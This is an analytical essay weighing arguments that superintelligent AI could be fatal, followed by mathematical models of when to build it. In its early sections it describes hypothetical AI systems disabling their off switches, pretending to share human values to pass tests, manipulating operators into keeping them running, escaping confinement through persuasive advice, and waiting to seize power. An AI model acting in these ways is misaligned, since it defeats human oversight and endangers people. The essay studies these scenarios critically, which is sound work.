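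Suppose a machine has a 99 per cent chance of finishing its task if it leaves its off switch alone and a 99.9 per cent chance if it disables the switch. If only the task counts, it disables the switch to gain the extra 0.9 percentage points. If it also applies a penalty for overriding people equal to 1 per cent of the task's value, it leaves the switch alone. But if its goal is open-ended, such as making as much money as possible, and controlling the world's resources would let it achieve a million times more, a penalty that small would no longer restrain it. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", and he thinks defenders of the argument have to show that people will build machines liable to it, or machines that give far too little weight to human disempowerment.

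MIRI expects dangerous machines because companies want systems that can complete long and difficult projects, which takes tenacity. This is a good reason to expect persistent machines, but a persistent machine need not have unlimited ambition. A builder who overcomes every obstacle to finishing a house still stops when the house is finished. But many goals that people would pay to have a machine pursue have no natural end, and one machine with such a goal might be enough to destroy humanity.

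Thorstad's example also makes the argument depend more on training. He leaves the bank alone because of values he already has, so a machine would need similar values to show similar restraint.

### What training produces

Engineers build a modern AI system with a training process that adjusts a vast network of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals into it directly, and they understand the result poorly. MIRI distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The developers may choose a goal that leaves out something important, which is a failure of *outer alignment*. Or they may choose a good goal but end up with a machine that has a different one, which is a failure of *inner alignment*. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, since the choice of goal hardly matters if nobody can get it into the machine.

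Thorstad describes small examples of both. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they put it somewhere full of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. MIRI's larger example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains by reproductive success alone, but people came to want things that had been correlated with it, such as sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were useful until people invented junk food.

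Thorstad accepts that training will go wrong to some degree but doubts that the errors will be catastrophic. The agents in these experiments were very simple, and he expects the range of errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train on more varied material. He also tried a case invented by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o whether it would do the same if it were a superintelligence with this aim. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

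That conversation is weak evidence about what a machine would do with real power. MIRI writes that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish "without thereby having human values". Developers train these models to give answers that people approve of, so a model will probably give a good answer whether or not it has good goals. But the experiments with tomatoes and keys are also weak evidence for a catastrophe. They show that training can miss its target, but not how far it will miss with a system that fully understands what its makers meant.

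MIRI compares the outcome to a lottery in which most tickets lose, because most possible goals are incompatible with human life. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise presents loss of control as the one easy prediction in a field where the details are hard to foresee. But training selects for behaviour that people like, rather than picking goals at random. A machine that cares about people would behave that way, and so would one that only pretends to care. Someone who thinks the outcome is probably fatal has to explain why training would more often produce the second kind.

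MIRI's best argument is that training tends to find simple solutions that are just good enough, and a goal only loosely connected with human welfare may be good enough to pass every test people can set. This may be right, but pretending to care is not obviously simpler than caring. A machine that pretends must understand human welfare well enough to pass the tests and also hide its real goal.

### Whether anyone could correct the mistake

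Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, answered the common objection that people could simply switch the machine off. In the passage, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

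Good's machine uses no force until late in the story. People follow its advice because each recommendation seems reasonable, and they can reach its power supply for most of that time. They could prevent this particular scenario with a rule that gives the machine no say in choosing its operators. It is harder to answer his general point that an off switch protects people only while someone who can use it also wants to. MIRI adds that economies will come to depend on advanced AI, making it increasingly expensive to shut down.

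Locking the machine up has similar difficulties. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and can send them only a little information. One minute for the jailers would be nearly two years for him, giving him plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set him free. The jailers could ignore all his advice, but then they would have no reason to keep him.

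MIRI's deeper objection is that people would have to solve alignment on the "first critical try". Engineers normally make things safe by letting them fail and then fixing them. With superintelligence, the failure that matters is an attempted takeover, which a machine has no reason to try until it can succeed. MIRI compares testing a weaker system to choosing a ruler by giving the candidate power in a board game where he knows he is being watched. Good's docility proviso raised a related question, whether docility in one generation of machines carries over to the next.

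Slower progress would ease the problem. If it took ten years rather than a week to get from a system that people can contain to one they cannot, researchers could study several generations of machines in between. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. One of his reasons, according to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that good ideas become harder to find. Spending on drug and agricultural research has brought rapidly diminishing returns, and he expects the same in AI.

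Defenders of the argument can accept diminishing returns, because a machine might outmatch humanity by being fast and numerous, even if no single copy were vastly cleverer than the best scientists. MIRI imagines at minimum a small nation of brilliant researchers working ten thousand times faster than people do, which would fit about two hundred years of thinking into each week. It admits that experiments would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster doesn't make shopping a hundred times quicker. The size of that slowdown is one of the most important unknowns in the argument, because it determines how much time people would have to notice that something is wrong.

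Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts a queen and a rook ahead can beat the best program, and humanity starts with all the power stations, factories and armies. This head start would matter a great deal in an early conflict, but less after people had handed much of this over to AI systems, and a superintelligence could wait until then.

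Early warnings are probably the best hope here. A system only just clever enough to deceive its makers will sometimes do it badly and get caught, as some have in experiments. MIRI expects some people to conclude, wrongly, from these clumsy attempts that deception is harmless. Developers who train against visible scheming may also teach systems to hide it, and a developer who recognises the danger can't stop less careful rivals from going ahead. These are serious problems with how people will respond to warnings, but they don't show that no useful warning will come.

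### Whether losing control means extinction

A machine that had taken over might have several reasons to kill people even if it didn't hate them. MIRI mentions that people could threaten it by building a rival, and that they need air, water, land and sunlight that it could use for other things. It might also kill them by accident. If it built factories that copied themselves, their waste heat alone could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

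Some economists' reasoning suggests that an advanced AI would keep people alive to trade with. According to the principle of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything still gains by trading with one that is worse at everything. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. People stopped trading with horses once they had cars. The principle also does not guarantee the weaker party enough to live on. If an hour of human work is worth less to the AI than the energy in an hour's worth of food, people could trade freely and still starve.

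But horses did survive the car, because people like them. A machine that cared even slightly about humanity might leave it the Earth, since nearly all the matter and energy the machine could use is elsewhere. This is a real gap in the argument, because training on human writing and human approval might well leave some trace of concern for people, even in a machine with the wrong goals overall. That concern would have to be for actual living people, though. A machine that valued something only loosely like them, such as endless recordings of human praise, could get what it valued without keeping anyone alive.

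### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national income, so companies that want customers need people to have wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did this work more cheaply, people would lose that bargaining power.

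States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to give citizens less say. Kulveit and colleagues expect something roughly similar where most revenue comes from taxing AI companies. A government with an AI-run police force would also no longer face the risk that officers refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies have usually faced a limit, because an ideology that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could spread one without human followers.

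The obvious remedies may only move the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but become dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Wealthy companies can also spend money to change the law and public opinion, so weakness in one system spreads to the others.

Solving alignment for each machine would not necessarily prevent disaster. Every company could have an AI manager that faithfully does what its shareholders ask, and each manager could correctly advise replacing human staff, since a company that keeps them will lose to competitors that don't. The managers might even warn that the overall result will be terrible, but no single company can prevent it by holding back. Governments competing for military strength face the same pressure.

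Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Extinction could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, or if nobody found it profitable to maintain the supply chains that feed people. Extinction is the least convincing part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a world to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they can't understand, but cattle are in no danger of extinction. For humanity to die out, even the people who own land and AI companies would have to lose them. That could happen, because property rights depend on somebody enforcing them, but it is a further step. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

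In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects instead that accounts of this kind include every process that would reinforce the decline and none that would check it, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People usually form movements and fight over technologies that threaten their position, and they may do so before the technology arrives. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people then decide whether to go through.

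Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the reply that people would notice and resist. They answer that those who resist lose ground to competitors. For example, a country that limits AI to protect its citizens may fall behind countries that do not. Neither side measures how strong the resistance or the competitive pressure would be. Jedlička is right to expect people to fight back, but he does not show that they would win, and a major conflict over AI would itself be dangerous.

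### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human control. They reject the picture of AI as an approaching superintelligence. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting those products adopted across society. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators move slowly.

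Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A machine may be able to run a hospital, but it has power over the hospital only if people grant it, and they normally require it to prove itself on less important work first. A machine that took instructions disastrously literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something vital. Besides aligning a system, engineers can monitor it, restrict what it can reach and install mechanisms that cut it off when it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from surprises. They warn, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

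This argument works well against scenarios in which people give an untested machine control of the world, but less well against a machine that behaves perfectly on minor tasks because it is waiting for major ones. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also doesn't limit what an AI company does with its strongest system in its own laboratory. If that system could escape and acquire resources, it wouldn't matter that most businesses had yet to adopt it.

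*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that AI differs because people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to become the supervision of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate those supervisory jobs, because a company that checks its machines' decisions will be slower than one that doesn't. Slow adoption would not rule out the catastrophe they describe, which is also gradual. The normal-technology view therefore depends on laws, liability and customers to keep human supervision worth paying for, even when machines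 are better at the work.

### Could be fatal, is probably fatal, is fatal whoever builds it

The claim that building superintelligence *could* be fatal only requires each step of an argument like these to be possible. None of the replies shows that any step is impossible. Thorstad argues that nobody has established that AI would seek power with catastrophic results. Even if he is right, there could still be a substantial chance that it would.

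The argument that building advanced AI would *probably* be fatal through a takeover requires each of its five steps to be likely given the steps before it. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. The orthogonality thesis is close to certain, so the result depends mainly on how far training misses its intended goals, whether people catch the failure in time, and whether the machine would leave anyone alive. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares calls their thesis unproven for similar reasons, because they do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a takeover would succeed, or what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

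Gradual disempowerment is a second way that advanced AI could kill everyone, so it raises the overall risk. If a takeover has a 33 per cent chance of killing everyone, and gradual disempowerment does so in 30 per cent of the remaining cases, the overall chance is 53 per cent. The fatality claim would then be true, even though humanity would probably survive either danger alone.

The stronger claim that superintelligence is fatal *whoever builds it* requires that training fail for even the most careful developer, and that a developer looking for warnings miss them or be unable to act on them. MIRI accepts this and says it makes no difference whether the builder is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Gradual disempowerment does not support so strong a claim, because it depends on competition, and a single cautious builder with no rivals might avoid it. Nielsen's worry about obedient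 machines in the hands of a dictator or a cult supports the claim even less, because that danger depends on who the builder is.

MIRI's claim applies to superintelligent machines whoever builds them, but only if they are built with anything like present methods and understanding. It expects that safer methods exist in principle, though finding them might take several generations of researchers, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to halt development. They think a later superintelligence, built by people who understood what they were making, might not be fatal.

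## Models of when building gives humanity the best chance

Waiting to build superintelligence may make it safer but prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this trade-off. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into them, but the models help show which numbers matter most.

### Binder's model

The simplest model is Binder's (2021), which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises. All that counts in it is whether humanity survives. Until the launch, humanity faces a constant background hazard *d*. A launch in year *T* kills everyone with probability *x*(*T*). If the launch succeeds, the machine removes all other dangers for good. Humanity's chance of survival is then

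exp(−*dT*) × (1 − *x*(*T*)),

where exp(−*dT*) is the chance of living through the wait and 1 − *x*(*T*) is the chance of surviving the launch.

Suppose the launch risk starts at *x*₀ and safety research reduces it at a rate *s*, so that *x*(*T*) = *x*₀ exp(−*sT*). One more year of waiting cuts the launch risk by about *s* × *x*. It also costs humanity about *d* × (1 − *x*), because people who die of something else lose only the chance they had of surviving the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost. The two are equal when the launch risk has fallen to

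*x* = *d*/(*s* + *d*),

and this happens in year *T* = (1/*s*) × ln(*x*₀(*s* + *d*)/*d*). If the launch risk is already below that level, humanity does best to launch at once.

Bostrom describes the best moment to launch as the one when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, *d*. This is correct, but easy to misread. Safety here means the chance of a safe launch, 1 − *x*, so that chance must be growing at the rate *d*. Comparing *d* with *s*, the rate at which the risk falls, would be a mistake. With *s* constant at 5 per cent and *d* at 0.1 per cent, it would imply waiting forever, because *s* would always be higher.

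Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent today and falls at 5 per cent a year, halving about every fourteen years. These numbers and the background hazards in the table are illustrative.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival | Chance if launched now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4 years | 17% | 80.3% | 80% |
| 0.1% | about 46 years | 2% | 94% | 80% |
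| 0.001% | about 138 years | 0.02% | 99.8% | 80% |

At a hazard of 0.1 per cent, the first year of waiting cuts the launch risk by about one percentage point, while the hazard lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than a tenth of a point, so waiting is clearly better. At a hazard of 1 per cent, waiting for the best length of time raises the chance of survival by less than half a point compared with launching immediately. Above 1.25 per cent, launching immediately is best.

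The best date therefore depends heavily on the background hazard. If people wait 46 years because they think the hazard is 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, their chance of survival is 62 per cent instead of 80. If they make the opposite mistake and launch after four years, their chance is 83 per cent instead of 94. Someone who thinks the two hazards equally likely should wait about 15 years.

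McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests a simpler rule. Delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the other risks, and to increase it otherwise. This is a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out how fast the risk from AI is falling. For example, with a launch risk of 20 per cent and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, delay increases the total risk, contrary to the rule, if safety research reduces the launch risk by less than 0.4 per cent a year.

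### Never building it

If humanity never builds superintelligence, its chance of surviving *T* years in this model is exp(−*dT*), which falls towards zero as *T* grows. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, that chance drops below one half after about 693 years. In its constant-hazard form, the necessity claim is therefore that if nothing else ever reduces the hazard, humanity will certainly die out unless it builds superintelligence.

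It follows that over an unlimited future, any launch with some chance of success is better than never launching. Even a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone would be acceptable, if there were no way to reduce it. Taking that gamble looks much less sensible over a limited period. At a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years without the machine, but only a 10 per cent chance if it takes the gamble. The gamble gives better odds of survival only over periods longer than about 2,300 years.

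Launching now at a 20 per cent risk gives humanity a better chance than never launching only over periods longer than about 223 years. Waiting 46 years and then launching is better than launching now over any period long enough to include the later launch. It is also better than never launching over periods longer than about 66 years. The case for building eventually is therefore much stronger than the case for building now.

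The constant hazard is a strong assumption. If the hazard is instead 0.1 per cent a year today and halves every century without any help from superintelligence, the hazards of all future years add up to about 0.14, and humanity has an 87 per cent chance of surviving forever. The necessity claim is false in this case, and launching now at a 20 per cent risk is worse than never launching. But the chance of survival is highest, at 94 per cent, if humanity spends about 54 years making the machine safer and then launches it.

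### Changing the assumptions

In Binder's model, a successful launch ends all danger. If the machine instead only halves the background hazard, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, each year of waiting adds 0.05 percentage points of avoidable risk rather than 0.1. The best wait then rises from 46 to about 60 years. Humanity has about a 58 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, compared with 37 per cent if it never builds the machine, though it still dies out eventually. If the world is as dangerous after the launch as before it, perhaps because rival governments control obedient machines, building at any date only adds the risk of the launch.

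The model also keeps the background hazard fixed during the wait, although it may rise. AI systems just short of superintelligence might start wars by accident or help terrorists make pathogens. If such systems raised the hazard from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the best wait would shrink from 46 years to about four. This doesn't necessarily mean people should hurry to superintelligence now, because they could stop before building the systems that make waiting dangerous.

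*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this late stage in more detail. Its model starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Running a system carries a state hazard, and training a stronger one carries a step hazard that depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. If a company slows down and does nothing else, it faces the same step hazard and more months of state hazard. Slowing down helps only if safety research makes the systems less dangerous in the meantime.

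In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of humans irreversibly losing control over eighteen months. This figure is a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then supposes that rivals allow the company to delay by at most a year. The company could spend that year on safety research, then repeat its original development schedule. Because computing power quadruples over the year, capability research would need only an eighth of the company's computers instead of half, and the freed share could be used for safety. This reduces the risk to 8 per cent if safety research is just productive enough for the plan to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling.

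A fall from 75 to 8 per cent would take about 45 years at the 5 per cent rate in the example above, so the two models differ greatly on how much a year of preparation reduces the risk. Gan says that nobody has measured this. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes in his scenario, no plan could both stay below the risk ceiling and meet the deadline.

The next table shows the results of Binder's model at different speeds of safety research, assuming a background hazard of 0.1 per cent and a launch risk of 20 per cent today.

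| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% or less | none | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | about 79 years | 9% | 84% |
| 5% | about 46 years | 2% | 94% |
| 50% | about 9 years | 0.2% | 99% |

Bostrom also finds, in a model that counts the lives of people now alive, that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, a short wait brings most of the available safety, and when it is very slow, even a long wait brings almost none. The second result makes an almost unsolvable safety problem a reason to go ahead, but it depends on the assumption that humanity is otherwise certain to die out. If the background hazard would halve every century on its own, someone who faced a 20 per cent launch risk that would never fall should not build the machine.

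Safety research might also make progress at first and then stall. If the launch risk could never fall below 10 per cent, the best wait would be about 35 years, with a chance of survival of about 85 per cent. McAleese mentions that the risk could even rise during a delay, through war or a *hardware overhang*, in which computing power accumulates while development is on hold, so that whoever resumes it can advance very suddenly. But he also thinks cognitive enhancement could reduce the risk from AI, which is a reason to expect a long delay to help.

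Perhaps the most important assumption is that researchers learn at the same rate whether or not they have anything like a superintelligence to study. Suppose instead that they can make no progress until near-superintelligent systems exist, and that they then reduce the launch risk by 20 per cent a year while the systems raise the background hazard to 1 per cent. Waiting before such systems exist is then useless. Once they exist, the best wait is about seven years, and the chance of survival from that point is about 89 per cent. Bostrom similarly recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

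But a late pause doesn't reduce the dangers that come before it. In Gan's model, research on stronger systems may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date before the final system arrives, but all the earlier systems run with less protection. One of them could already be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. So even if safety research needs advanced systems, that alone doesn't justify rushing towards them.

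Binder's model also has a single decision-maker who cares about all of humanity. A government that cares only about its own survival might see a 1 per cent chance each year that a rival will destroy it. It should then launch once the launch risk falls to 17 per cent, even if the hazard to humanity as a whole is only 0.1 per cent. That gives humanity an 83 per cent chance of survival instead of 94 per cent. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise conclude that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology.

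### Growing out of danger

In Binder's model, only superintelligence reduces the background hazard. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, proposes that wealth might reduce it. Researchers in his model can develop either consumer goods or ways to stay safe. Poor people accept some danger in exchange for more goods. As they get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they move resources into safety. The risk of extinction therefore rises and later falls, forming a hump-shaped Kuznets curve whose peak is the time of perils.

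Faster growth increases the risk in each dangerous year but shortens the dangerous period. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that people may do better to get through this period quickly and become rich enough to invest heavily in safety. But Aschenbrenner himself found that if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly, a catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable.

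According to a *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad thinks this is the best argument for the time of perils, but he objects that the 2020 model makes risk depend on consumption. The worst dangers plausibly come from technology, and a society that consumes less still knows how to make pathogens. This was a good objection, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) have since built a new model, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, in which technology raises risk directly.

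The first model has no safety policy. The hazard depends only on the level of technology, and humanity passes through each level once. If it moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level and accumulates half the total hazard. Suppose the yearly hazards on the way to safety add up to 0.4, which gives a 67 per cent chance of survival. Doubling the speed reduces the total to 0.2 and raises the chance to 82 per cent. If higher levels never become safe enough, the total is infinite and the chance of long-run survival is zero, with or without a temporary acceleration.

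Stopping is the worst option in this version, because humanity stays at one level of danger forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such disasters happened often enough, they would presumably not survive. The reasoning is sound if every danger is a state risk.

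This does not yet explain why higher levels of technology should be safer. So Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides what share *k* of possible consumption to allow, giving up the rest for safety. If *A* is the level of technology, people consume *A* × *k*, and the hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *k*^β. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if *k* stays the same. But β is larger than α, so the planner could always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

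Whether the planner does enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, the value of a further 1 per cent increase in consumption halves each time consumption quadruples. The value of survival approaches a fixed amount. The planner balances the two, and so eventually halves the hazard each time consumption quadruples. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard does not fall fast enough and extinction is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is above 1. The planner need not care much about the distant future, since the discount rate is 2 per cent a year.

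In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks about 25 years from now and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving forever, though this is not a forecast, because they chose some of the values partly to make the graph clear. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises the chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of hazard. An extra one-off risk of about 1.1 per cent would cancel that gain. If bringing superintelligence forward were worth no more than ten years of ordinary progress, even a small increase in launch risk would therefore outweigh the benefit.

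A superintelligence that ended the background hazard altogether would be worth much more. In the same simulation, launching such a machine would be better than never building it as long as the launch risk was below 35 per cent. But Binder assumes that the machine could end the hazard, and nothing in the growth model supports that assumption.

### When faster progress is more dangerous

Acceleration helps in the growth model because it shortens the time spent in dangerous conditions. If the danger comes from making new discoveries, a faster pace also brings more of them each year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without a safety policy, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years. The total risk halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. A value of 1 means that the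 risk from each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are going on. Values above 1 would fit a world where people are less careful when too much is happening at once.

Policy can change this. Once the planner is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration reduces total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This is because faster progress prompts more precautions, and in this model each precaution protects against everything going on at the time. For example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are at work. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself, and that their model isn't a thorough study of transition risk.

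When both kinds of danger are present, there is a best speed. Let the state hazard be *a* per year and the hazard from discovery be *bv*², where *v* is the speed of progress and today's speed is 1. The risk for each unit of progress is *a*/*v* + *bv*, which is smallest when *v* is the square root of *a*/*b*. If the two hazards are equal today, the present speed is best. If the discovery hazard is four times the state hazard, half the present speed is best. The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the same general point that the safest rate of growth may be limited but stays above zero whenever there is any state risk. The revised paper (2025) concludes that the safest rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

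None of this shows that people should build superintelligence quickly. In the growth model, all technology speeds up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only the dangerous part turns possible survival into certain extinction. Speeding up AI but not the methods for controlling it would be an acceleration of that kind. They also assume that governments will respond to danger as a sensible planner would, though they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy falls far short of this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think only a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer when the danger is a state risk. But launching a superintelligence is a step risk, so a brief failure at the wrong time could be enough.

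### What a delay costs

All these models measure success by the chance of survival and give no value to reaching a good future sooner. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) offers a justification for this, but begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly ten trillion stars. If about ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. For minds running on computers instead of in biological bodies, Bostrom estimates a loss of about 10²⁹ lives a second.

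But extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay would lose only a small part of them. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of it, about as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed.

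That figure expresses how much delay a gain in safety is worth, but it isn't advice to wait for millions of years, because humanity would have to survive the wait. A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point in about ten years, so in the example above, a delay that made the launch one point safer would be worthwhile only if it were shorter than about twelve years. Bostrom's conclusion still holds if the percentage point is a *net* gain, after subtracting the risk of waiting. His argument rules out accepting extra risk just to get the benefits a few decades sooner.

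The exchange rate also depends on the future being very long and on later years counting as much as earlier ones. If humanity could expect only another thousand years after a successful launch, a percentage point of safety would be worth about ten years of delay. If people valued each year 1 per cent less than the year before, that percentage point would be worth about one year. Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting of the future, but it could hardly hold at that rate.

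Bostrom's conclusion changes most for people who hold a person-affecting view, because they don't count the possible people of the distant future. He accepts that they must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

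## Models that count the lives of people now alive

A person can die while humanity survives, so waiting is far more dangerous for a person than for the species. In Binder's model, the best wait for the species is about 46 years if the launch risk is 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, and the yearly background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent. Someone with 40 years left to live has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, mostly from disease and old age. If a successful superintelligence would cure those, another year of waiting lowers this person's chance of benefiting by about two percentage points and makes the launch only one point safer, so by the same formula it is best for them to launch at once.

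### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, studies a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and that the planner should accept a much larger total risk if the AI makes people live longer.

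A simple example with illustrative numbers shows where both results come from. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and that growth stops when the planner switches it off. Running it for another year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. If they now value it at six times, the planner should keep the AI running. But the ratio rises as people get richer, for the same reason as in Aschenbrenner's model, and once it passes ten the planner should switch the AI off.

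How soon that happens depends on γ, the same measure of diminishing value as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. If γ is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows about 55-fold, and humanity has a 33 per cent chance of dying out in that time. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of extinction of about 4 per cent.

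If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven risk of extinction to get it. But if the AI doubled people's lifespans, they could accept a 50 per cent risk even with no gain in consumption, because they would have more years in which to enjoy what they have, instead of more and more consumption in the same years.

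Houlden (2024) summarizes Jones's paper for non-economists and adds two factors, economic growth that doesn't depend on AI and safety progress from pausing or investing in safety. Both should make the planner more cautious, since people would get richer even without AI and a later AI would be safer.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom begins by treating longer life as the only benefit of advanced AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The patient might die during the operation but could gain many years of healthy life. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, where declining to play is safe, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

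His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives people 40 more years on average. He supposes that a superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever

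(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

Some readers on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, objected that he could as easily have picked a million years as 1,400. He agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary and said he had chosen it to show that life expectancy rises even at high levels of risk. The break-even risk of 97 per cent depends mostly on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44 per cent. Even immortality would raise it only to 45 per cent, so the exact life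 expectancy chosen matters little once later years are discounted.

The surgery analogy is also weak regardless of the numbers, because a patient who chooses an operation risks only his own life, while a failed AI launch would also kill people who were willing to wait for it.

### How long to wait

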